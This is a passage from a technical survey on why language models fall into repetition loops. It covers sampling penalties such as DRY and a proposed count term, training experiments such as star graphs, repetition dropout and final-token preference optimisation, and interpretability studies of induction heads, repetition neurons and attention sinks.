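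Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier still. Under top-p at 0.9, a lock requires the repeating token to have a probability of 0.9, which is log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the required log-odds to 0.7 × 2.20 = 1.54, a probability of 0.823. If a single rival has the remaining probability, the lower temperature raises the repeating token to 0.9, and top-p then removes the rival. If several rivals share the remainder, an even lower probability can be enough. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature first by default, whereas llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first and so keeps the threshold at 0.9.

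In practice, many loops reach the token limit without locking. Chen and Wang ran two models at temperature 0.6 with no truncation, so that no position could lock. Each model generated 360 structured outputs, and Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of them and Llama-3.1-8B in 40. With the developers' recommended truncation at the same temperature, the counts were 59 and 54. Raising the temperature to 1 without truncation reduced the counts to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% under the recommended settings.

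### Bounded and growing penalties

Whether a penalty can break a lock depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. A presence penalty stays fixed. At best, a setting of 1 raises the top-p threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and a setting of 3 raises it to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often pushes the probability of the repeated token past these levels, and when it does, the penalty only delays the lock. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the spans locked. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, the model that locked least often without penalties.

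A frequency penalty keeps growing with each occurrence of a token only if it counts over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts over the last 64 tokens, so a token's count can't rise above 64. In the same ten models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with that window left most spans locked, while a frequency penalty over the full text left none locked at the end. The model is guaranteed to escape once the penalty exceeds its preference for the repeating token over tokens it has not used yet. Competing tokens that have already appeared help less, because the penalty lowers their logits too.

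Penalties that grow each time a token recurs also suppress repetition that a text needs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7, but it also reduced the share of requested items that the model produced from 66% to 43%.

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) measured a further flaw in the multiplicative penalty. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a model's zero point is arbitrary. But the penalty divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones, so its strength depends on that zero point. Suppose a token that has already appeared has a logit of 10 and a new token has 9. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the first to 7.7, so the new token now has the higher logit. If the logits are 2 and 1 instead, the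 probabilities before the penalty are the same, but the penalty lowers the first only to 1.5, so the repeated token still has the higher logit.

Hollows ran five models twice with a repetition penalty of 1.3, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Between 58% and 96% of greedy tokens differed between the two runs, whereas none differed with a presence penalty. Most of the differences follow from an early change in the text, since two texts that have diverged rarely match again.

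The same penalty of 1.3 damaged structured output, which has to reuse brackets, commas and quotation marks. On 200 real-world JSON formats, the share of valid outputs from a Qwen coding model fell from 97% to 23%. With a penalty of 1.1, it was still 95.5%, so the harm comes from strong settings. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits restored validity to 97% but suppressed repetition less at the same setting.

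### DRY and its blind spot

DRY penalises tokens that would extend a repeated sequence, rather than every reused token. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurs earlier. If this run has M ≥ 2 tokens, DRY lowers the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence by 0.8 × 1.75^(M−2), with the default settings in llama.cpp. For a match of 10 tokens, the penalty is about 70 logits. In an ordinary loop the match keeps getting longer, so the penalty soon exceeds any logit advantage of the token that would continue the loop.

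Weidmann and colleagues showed that DRY works because it matches sequences. They compared it with a placebo that changed the logits equally often but ignored matches. Across three models, the share of tokens that extended a repeated run of at least four tokens was 12.4% without intervention, 12.1% with the placebo and 6.5% with DRY.

DRY uses sequence breakers to protect formatting that repeats by design, such as speaker labels. These are tokens containing a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. DRY never penalises them, and a match can't extend across them. Without breakers, DRY wrongly penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often.

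Chen and Wang found that breakers also cap DRY's penalty. If the longest breaker-free stretch in a repeated span has g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the span repeats. Colons and quotation marks are breakers, and JSON records and quoted dialogue are full of them, so DRY is weakest on these kinds of text, which also loop the most.

To test this, the researchers inserted a colon at regular intervals into 40 sentences per model and repeated the result. The table shows how many of the spans that lock under top-p at 0.9 stayed locked when they added DRY:

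| Tokens between colons | Largest possible penalty (logits) | Spans still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | 0% |

With semicolons, which are not breakers, none of the 2,843 spans stayed locked. The same pattern held in free generation with six models, where 199 loops occurred despite DRY and none went more than seven tokens without a breaker.

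Chen and Wang therefore propose a count term that ignores breakers. For each possible next token, it counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already occurred followed by that token. At the second occurrence, it subtracts 0.8 from the token's logit, and this penalty triples with each further occurrence, reaching 65 logits at the sixth. The strongest preference for a loop over unused tokens that they measured beyond the top-p threshold was 37.6 logits.

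They tested the count term on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. They also measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but for only two of the models:

| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% |
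| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% |
| With the count term only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% |

The count term lets a loop begin but soon ends it. With DRY added, the loops that still appeared in Qwen3-4B ended after a median of six copies. Some outputs produced near-duplicates instead of exact copies. The share of outputs with mostly near-identical lines but no verbatim loop rose from 9% to 12% for Qwen3-4B and from 18% to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the total share of repetitive outputs fell for both models.

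### The cost in accuracy

On MATH-500, DRY lowered accuracy by 14.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 11.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the losses were 2.5 and 5.1 points. Mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, and DRY begins to penalise a repeated expression at its third token. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. With DRY on, Qwen reached the token limit on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that it solved only without DRY.

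Weidmann and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K, where Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. They limited DRY's search for matches to the last 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the tests by Chen and Wang. With the shorter range, Qwen3-4B scored 5 points higher on MATH-500, but still 9.2 points lower than with the recommended settings. Model size may explain some of the remaining difference, but neither team ran the same test on both small and large models. DRY's effect on accuracy therefore needs to be measured for each model and task.

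The count term alone avoids this loss because 24 matching tokens are rarer in mathematical working than three. But on four of the five models, it yielded 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points fewer of the requested items than DRY did. It also interferes with requests for verbatim copies. In a test of 160 such requests, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times with the recommended settings, 76 times with the count term and 29 times with DRY.

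### How the loop began

The survival formula assumes that a loop has already started. Pipis and colleagues attribute the start of loops in reasoning models to learning errors, which the formula doesn't model. The formula also uses measured probabilities without explaining why they rise, although Duan and colleagues observed that attention concentrates on the recent copies during a loop.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it at each step. The chance that repetition dominates a text is at most the entry risk multiplied by the staying probability raised to the power of the number of steps the loop must last. If a loop must last 100 steps to dominate, a staying probability of 0.99 multiplies the entry risk by 37%, while 0.95 multiplies it by 0.6%. A small reduction in the staying probability can therefore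 prevent many long loops, even if just as many loops begin.

Whether a loop continues also depends on its first few tokens. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model generate 1,000 texts and found where each loop began. They replaced the loop's first two tokens with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p at 0.9.

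Farid had less success with a similar method in GPT-2. Deleting each loop back to its first token and sampling again at temperature 0.5 removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive. The two experiments differ in model, sampler and definition of repetition, so they don't directly contradict each other. Farid's result shows that a model can leave an exact loop and still write repetitive text, perhaps because the earlier text still makes the same phrases more likely.

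The formula also applies only to verbatim repetition. In a soft loop, details such as item numbers change, so the text never repeats exactly. Unresolved self-correction fits the formula's assumptions even less. When Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems at temperature 0.2, 13 of 18 reasoning traces used up their token budget. None contained an exact loop, because the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words.

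## Training experiments: how models come to prefer repetition

The survival formula takes a model's preference for repetition as given. To learn how models acquire that preference, researchers change the task, the training text or the training objective and count the resulting loops. Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to steps that a model fails to learn, whereas *Repetition In Repetition Out* attributes them to repetition in the training text.

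### A hard step loses to an easy one

A step in a reasoning trace can make progress, like the next line of a proof, or repeat earlier content, like restating the question. Restating is easy to learn because the words are already in the context. The correct next line is harder to learn because a model may be unable to distinguish it from several plausible alternatives. Pipis and colleagues show that training then divides the correct step's probability among the alternatives but leaves the easy step's probability intact.

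Their Proposition 3.1 assumes n equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind i, the training data take the correct action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀, the same in every context, with probability p. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart has to use one set of probabilities q for all of them. Its average training loss is

−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

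Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this loss is lowest when the learner matches each action's overall frequency, with q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each hard action.

Suppose the easy action has probability p = 0.3 and the learner confuses the correct action with four others, making n = 5 hard actions it can't tell apart. Although 70% of the actions in the training data make progress, the learner gives each hard action a probability of only 0.7/5 = 0.14, so greedy decoding picks the easy action. This happens whenever p > (1 − p)/n, or equivalently n > (1 − p)/p. That threshold is about 2.3 for p = 0.3, so confusion among three actions is enough, and 9 for p = 0.1, so it takes ten.

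If the easy action leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding picks it again and the model loops. But an action can span many tokens, and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five hard actions began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would choose it. The crossover is therefore exact only when each action starts with a different token.

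### The star-graph experiments

Pipis and colleagues tested this on an artificial task for which they knew the correct probabilities. The task used star graphs, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central root, and added a start node that leads into the root. Each training example lists the connections in a randomly labelled graph, names the start and the goal (the end of one path), and gives a walk between them. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. They trained an 85-million-parameter model on two million examples and had it write walks on new graphs.

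Only the choice at the root is hard, because every other node has a single onward connection that the model can look up in the list. At the root, the model must choose the path that ends at the goal, and it can identify that path only by tracing it through the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), who devised the original task, had already found that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice.

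On graphs with five paths of four steps each, the model with greedy decoding mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never left the correct path, so the model learned to retry the same path after each jump back.

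The researchers therefore trained another model on walks that explored. At the root, these walks took the correct path with probability 0.5, took one of the four wrong paths with total probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. The model's accuracy was near zero with greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72.25% of cases.

When the paths had only two steps, the model learned to favour the correct one. It was almost always right at every temperature and hardly looped. Shrinking the model brought the loops back. On short-path graphs with a larger set of labels, greedy decoding jumped from the root to the start 0 times per walk with 12 layers, about 10 times with two and 53 times with one. This supports the idea that limited capacity is one reason small models loop more.

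The small models also overestimated the probability of the jump back. Averaged across walks, their estimates were 0.53 with one layer and 0.36 with two, compared with 0.3 in the training data. Proposition 3.1 predicts exactly 0.3, so something besides confusion among the paths must have contributed to the overestimate.

Higher temperature did not correct what the models had learned. On the long-path graphs with exploration, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model still chose the correct path too rarely and needed more attempts to reach the goal. Real models show a similar pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop but still write longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B.

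### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a second version of the task, the training walks chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the root. The trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths each time.

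Greedy decoding turned these slight preferences into loops. The model tried its most-visited path an average of 11.84 times per walk and reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested. At temperature 1, its walks were about as short as a perfect learner's (29.56 tokens versus 29.92). Raising the temperature can therefore be enough to prevent loops when the learning errors are small.

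From one visit to the root to the next, the model's first choice stayed the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so having taken it before can't explain why it stayed the same. Pipis and colleagues conclude that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to make the same errors at similar decision points.

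Learning errors are only part of the cause here. Even a perfect learner would assign equal probability to all five paths, and a greedy decoder that always broke ties the same way would repeat one path forever. Nothing in the training walks made a path less likely after it had failed. When the researchers changed the walks so that each visit to a path lowered its probability by 0.1, greedy decoding never retried a path and always found the goal.

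The two mechanisms can also combine. In another experiment with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. If a model can't distinguish the paths until it has tried one, then after a failed attempt it can identify only that path, and assigns it a probability of 0.125. It divides the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the failed path again. The trained model behaved much like this, with an accuracy of 15.0% under greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1.

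This resembles the trace about eight-digit numbers, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept returning to the same contradiction. Pipis and colleagues had the student and its teacher continue the trace from the first contradiction. In all five greedy continuations, the teacher corrected the mistake immediately, while the student repeated the loop two or three more times before identifying it. In 50 samples at temperature 0.7, the teacher escaped the loop every time and the student escaped it 19 times.

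Later in the same trace, the student kept relisting the same sets of three digits. The teacher also looped in all five greedy continuations from that point. It had solved the problem from the earlier point, so the student's confused reasoning in between probably contributed to the loop, an effect that neither mechanism explains.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* reports that in a substantial share of failed attempts on AIME 2025, the model resumed from steps it had already found to be wrong, and that larger models did this less. This is consistent with recurring errors, but the analysis covered only failed attempts, so it can't show whether returning to those steps caused the failures.

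The star-graph experiments show that learning errors can produce loops, but not how many loops in real models arise this way. Researchers can list every action and its correct probability on a graph, but in a written proof the same step can take many forms, and several causes of looping may act at once.

### Repetition in the training text

*Repetition In Repetition Out* proposes a simpler explanation, that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. The researchers sorted the text in each of five collections by how often pairs of neighbouring words recurred, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. However, the parts may also have differed in subject and style.

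To test the cause more directly, the researchers trained models on complete collections but hid some of the repetition. Their method, repetition dropout, picks repeated phrases at random during training and prevents the model from attending to them. The model then has to predict the text without relying on those phrases. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table shows the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output:

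| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repetition hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal texts | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Hiding repetition worked far better than hiding random tokens, but it made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 for the random-token control. Earlier mentions of a word evidently help a model predict later ones. When the researchers hid these mentions from an ordinary GPT-2 model, its predictions got noticeably worse for words tied to the text's topic, but not for grammatical words or set phrases.

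Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately, so models can't have learned sentence loops by direct imitation. They may instead learn to copy names and topic words, and then copy entire sentences in the same way. Repetition dropout supports this explanation because it interferes with copying while leaving the text unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the amount of repetition in a training text determines how often a model loops.

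The researchers also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of instructions and responses. In the first set, 5.5% of word pairs were repeats, and the share of repeats in the model's output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. In the second, which the researchers built from Wikipedia, 10.3% were repeats, and the share in the output rose to 54.1%. The two sets also differed in many other ways.

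### Is the training objective to blame?

Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which adjusts them to give each next token in the training text a higher probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that this objective is itself a primary cause of repetition. The objective does not specifically ensure that the correct token ranks first, which greedy decoding depends on. It also trains models only on human text, so they never learn to recover from their own mistakes.

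Repetition dropout is evidence that the maximum-likelihood objective alone doesn't cause loops, since the models trained with repetition hidden from them used the same objective. But the objective may still cause loops in combination with repetitive text. Proposition 3.1 also depends on it, because a model maximises likelihood by dividing probability among actions it can't tell apart.

A further, less decisive experiment in *Repetition In Repetition Out* used ScaleGrad, an earlier training method that favours words not yet in the text. ScaleGrad reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 47.1% to 12.5%. When it was applied to only 19% of the training words, the share was 17.5% if those words belonged to repetitions and 23.0% if they were chosen at random. Targeting repetition helped, but choosing words at random achieved most of the reduction.

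### How the two explanations fit together

Proposition 3.1 is consistent with both explanations. The value of p depends on the training data because it is the share of steps that repeat earlier work. If restating becomes more common and p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a loop requires confusion among only three actions instead of ten. Whether the model loops therefore depends both on how often the training text restates earlier steps and on how difficult the correct step is.

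The data and difficulty explanations also each account for something that the other doesn't. The two OpenThinker3 students both learned from QwQ-32B, but the smaller one loops three times as often, which the data alone would not predict. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why some chat models rarely loop on contest problems where the corresponding reasoning models get stuck in loops.

The two causes may also act at different stages of a loop. In the star-graph task with a hard choice at the root, the probability of jumping back did not rise as a loop went on. Pipis and colleagues then trained on data in which 0.1% of the examples were walks that only moved back and forth between the start and the root. With this data, the probability rose towards 1 in most walks as the loop continued. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of jumps from the root to the start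 increased from 6.16 to 33.52.

In this task, a hard choice started the loop and a few repetitive examples made it self-reinforcing. Real training data contains rare documents that repeat the same text many times, and these could have the same effect, but confirming this would require a test on a language model.

### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

A change in training may reduce loops without removing their cause. Welleck and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −ln(1 − q) for each token that has already appeared in the text and is not the correct next token, where q is the probability that the model gives it. The penalty is 2.3 when q is 0.9 but only 0.1 when q is 0.1. A second version also generates text during training and penalises tokens in repeated phrases. Both versions reduced repetition, which the researchers took as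 evidence that the ordinary objective was at fault.

Xu and colleagues aimed at self-reinforcement instead. Their method, DITTO, repeats a training sentence until it fills the model's input. It then trains the model to give each token half the probability that the same token had in the previous copy. *Repetition In Repetition Out* later tested both methods again. The table shows the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy output after training on Wikipedia articles:

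| Training method | Xu and colleagues | *Repetition In Repetition Out* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| Unlikelihood, first version | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Repetition dropout | Not tested | 2.1% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.3% |

DITTO halved repetition in the first study but reduced it by only about an eighth in the second. The studies used different models and output lengths, so the ranking of the methods may depend on the set-up. In the first study, DITTO also helped the model predict real text, lowering perplexity from 25.68 to 24.33. Using both versions of unlikelihood training reduced repetition further, to 7.6%, but the output usually had little to do with the prompt.

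Xu and colleagues also fed repeated sentences to the trained models. The probability of a sentence still rose with almost every copy after unlikelihood training, but fell rapidly after DITTO. Unlikelihood training therefore reduced repetition without removing the self-reinforcement that keeps loops going.

### Training on the token that starts a loop

A newer method, final-token preference optimisation, changes the model's preferences only at the point where a loop begins. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Antislop* to suppress overused phrases and names, such as "Elara" in stories. The method uses text cut off just before the unwanted phrase starts. It lowers the logit of the phrase's first token relative to several plausible alternatives, and a second term in the loss keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original logits.

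On a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, this method removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Using the same data, direct preference optimisation, a common way to train models on preferred and rejected responses, removed 80% to 82% of the phrases but lowered the quality score by 6 to 15 points.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, applies the method to loops under the name Antidoom. The company generated responses at low temperature and searched them for spans that occurred at least four times in a row. It marked the first token of the first repeat as rejected and paired it with up to 20 alternatives that the model had ranked highly. The most common tokens to start a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". These words are often useful, so the company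 reduced their share of the training examples to avoid damaging the model's reasoning.

Antidoom reduced the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, most at low temperatures. Liquid AI attributes the entire gain to fewer loops, because the training teaches nothing new about mathematics or code. That is plausible, but the company could test it by checking whether scores also changed on problems where the original model had not looped.

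Antidoom also changed how temperature affected accuracy. Before it, the LFM model scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best close to greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. For these models, much of the benefit of a higher temperature had apparently come from avoiding loops.

The developers of *Jais 3* used the same method on all six of their models. They measured loops on 3,061 prompts that they had not used for this training, at three temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6:

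| Model size (parameters) | Before training on example responses | After it | After final-token training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

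Training on example responses made every model loop more, so many of the loops arose at this stage, but it is unclear whether the examples were too repetitive or too hard to learn. Final-token training then made loops rare at every size and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. The later reward training also discouraged loops, because it gave no credit for mathematics and code answers that reached the length limit.

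The developers used the same detector to find training examples and to measure the result. It recognises only verbatim repetition, so it would miss a response that keeps correcting itself without settling on an answer. Duan and colleagues saw repetition in meaning before verbatim loops, which suggests that a model may already be stuck before it reaches the token that this training targets. The higher benchmark scores are therefore important evidence that at least some responses went on to reach an answer.

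The success of final-token training doesn't show why the models looped. The method makes already plausible alternatives more likely, without teaching the model which one is correct. In the star-graph example, lowering the probability of jumping back from 0.3 to below 0.14 would stop the greedy loop, but the model still couldn't distinguish the five paths. The same training could work just as well if the loops came from repetitive text. Liquid AI found that other tokens could start new loops after a first round of training, and that training for too long often created new loops. This suggests that the underlying cause can remain.

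As a remedy, Pipis and colleagues propose adding short hints to the teacher's traces at the steps that are hardest for the student to predict. This would also be a better test of their explanation. If loops became rarer while the amount of restating in the traces stayed the same, that would suggest the difficulty of those steps is a cause.

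## Measurements and edits inside the network

To find which parts of a network raise the probability of a repeated token, researchers either measure activity inside a model while it loops or change a component and check whether the loop stops. Training experiments show which conditions produce loops, but they don't identify these parts.

A Transformer processes text in layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while neurons respond to patterns in the hidden state of the current token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into logits. Researchers can set the output of a head or neuron to zero and run the model again, a test called ablation.

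### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. In the sequence a b c d e c d e, where each letter is one token, the head at the last e attends mostly to the c that followed the first e, and raises the logit of c. If the model writes c, the head then attends to the d that followed each earlier c, and the model keeps writing c d e. This works because an earlier layer has added to each position a record of the token before it.

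This procedure doesn't depend on meaning, which may explain why Xu and colleagues found that even random strings became more probable with repetition. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) identified induction heads by repeating sequences of 50 random tokens four times and ranking each head by how much attention it gave to earlier copies of the token that came next.

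Removing induction heads is a poor remedy for loops because they also have useful functions, such as helping a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label a new one, for instance to tell patterned strings like XHXH from unpatterned ones like ZEWF. Ablating three of the model's 1,024 heads cut the share of patterned strings it labelled correctly by about 76%. Ablating more heads also produced broken outputs, so some of the damage went beyond pattern matching.

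*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences in which repeating an item is natural, and found that induction heads in a Llama 2 model responded most strongly when a later phrase matched the wording of an earlier one.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts to loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they measured how much its average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the first repeat to the next 30. A few neurons had far larger increases than the rest, and the activation of the top ones kept rising as the loop continued. These neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

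The researchers then set these neurons to zero in 100 new texts per model, starting where each text had begun to repeat. This prevented repetition in up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings. Doing the same to random neurons prevented less. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. But the experiment measured how many loops stop without the neurons, not how many the neurons cause. Other components may take over when these neurons are off, and a neuron can help continue a loop that something else started.

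Raising the neurons' activation made many texts repetitive. In one example, a model writing about kitchen sinks finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying in general, not just particular tokens. Activating random neurons made fewer texts repetitive, but still many, so a disturbed network may fall into repetition for reasons unrelated to these neurons.

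Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads might detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, both are common in some of the same layers, but Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment in Pythia or Llama. Ablation supports a shared role in pattern matching. When Doan and colleagues switched off up to 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of Llama's layers, recognition of patterned examples fell by up to 60%, similar to the drop from ablating induction heads. The model also got better at recognising unpatterned examples, so part of the drop may have occurred because it became less likely to report a pattern in any example. The similarity between the drops also doesn't show that induction heads activate repetition neurons.

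Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition and only slightly impaired the model's ability to learn from examples. For this model, a neuron's layer mattered more than whether it was active during loops.

### Features shared with harmless repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

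x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, each d is a direction called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises nonzero strengths, so most are zero for any given token. To test a feature, researchers add a multiple of its direction to x and let the model continue.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that cause repetition in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first located the layers that most favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson" after a sentence like "He hit Jack Jack Jack". These layers were in the middle and at the end of the networks. They then amplified individual features in those layers and labelled a feature as a repetition feature if the output became repetitive enough. By this definition, amplifying a repetition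 feature must increase repetition, so that result is weak evidence about natural loops. The finding that deactivating the features reduced repetition is stronger evidence.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined loops that arose on their own. The activation of certain features rose sharply when endless repetition began and stayed high, but it remained near zero in responses without repetition. Suppressing these features reduced loops, and amplifying them caused repetition in normal responses. The same features also became active during harmless repetition, when the model restated a user's question or reproduced the options of a multiple-choice test, although the researchers had expected different features to be involved. Suppressing them could therefore also remove repetition that a task requires.

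### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

A few induction heads may come to dominate a model's output during repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that connect induction heads to repetition, but attributes loops to attention heads, neurons and features acting together. If a few heads dominated every loop, the same heads should dominate regardless of how the loop began.

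Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, produced the same loops from two kinds of prompt. They first gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and decoded greedily. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop after 82% of 16,000 openings. For each loop, they then wrote a second prompt containing only the repeated span, twice in a row.

Both prompts led to identical text, but the model assigned it different probabilities. After natural text, the model gave the loop tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After the copied prompt, the probability started much lower and rose steeply once the context held two copies.

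The researchers estimated whether each attention head on its own favoured the next loop token or its strongest rival. Two heads favoured the loop token after both natural text and the copied prompt, most strongly once two copies were in the context. Most other heads also slightly favoured it after natural text, but after the copied prompt most were close to neutral and several favoured the rival.

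These results count against a single mechanism, and they don't support the claim that a few heads dominate in loops that follow natural text. However, the head measurements are observational, and a head that favours a token may not affect the output. The natural prompts also contained more varied text, which gave more heads something to respond to. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), both conditions relied on the same two heads.

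The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. The model usually continued the original loop when the context already held several copies, but often repeated something else after natural text. Changing the sampler can therefore replace one loop with another, which researchers would miss if they only checked whether the original phrase had disappeared.

### Long runs of one token

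Repetition can also disrupt a part of the network unrelated to copying. When asked to repeat a single word many times, some language models eventually stop and write unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive far more attention than their content warrants. Sinks appear to help models write fluently by absorbing attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere.

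In the circuit, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later layer (a single one in Llama 2) respond to the mark by greatly enlarging that token's hidden state. Later layers then give that token high attention.

A long run of identical tokens disrupts the first stage. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens so far. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average is its own vector. If attention were spread evenly over k other tokens followed by n copies of one token, the other tokens' share would be k/(k + n). With 10 other tokens, that share is 50% after 10 copies and 1% after 990. As the run grows, the average therefore approaches what the head would output if the repeated token came first, and the first layer marks later copies as first tokens. These copies also become attention sinks, and the model's output goes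 wrong.

Yona and colleagues proved that this convergence happens as the run grows without limit, and observed it in Llama 2 with 500 copies. Ablating the sink neuron shrank the enlarged hidden states of the first token and the copies. A targeted correction based on this analysis prevented the failure without harming performance on other tasks. This is good causal evidence about why a model fails to continue a repetition, but it doesn't explain loops of whole sentences, in which neighbouring tokens differ.

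### Inside a reasoning loop

Duan and colleagues measured what changes when a reasoning model starts to loop, mainly in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. At the onset, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, dropped towards zero. They also compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. In deep loops, these states became almost identical.

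Simple classifiers could distinguish hidden states in loops from those in normal text with more than 99% accuracy, but they may only be detecting that the text already repeats. Similarly, hidden states in a loop should be nearly identical whatever caused it, because the model is processing nearly identical text.

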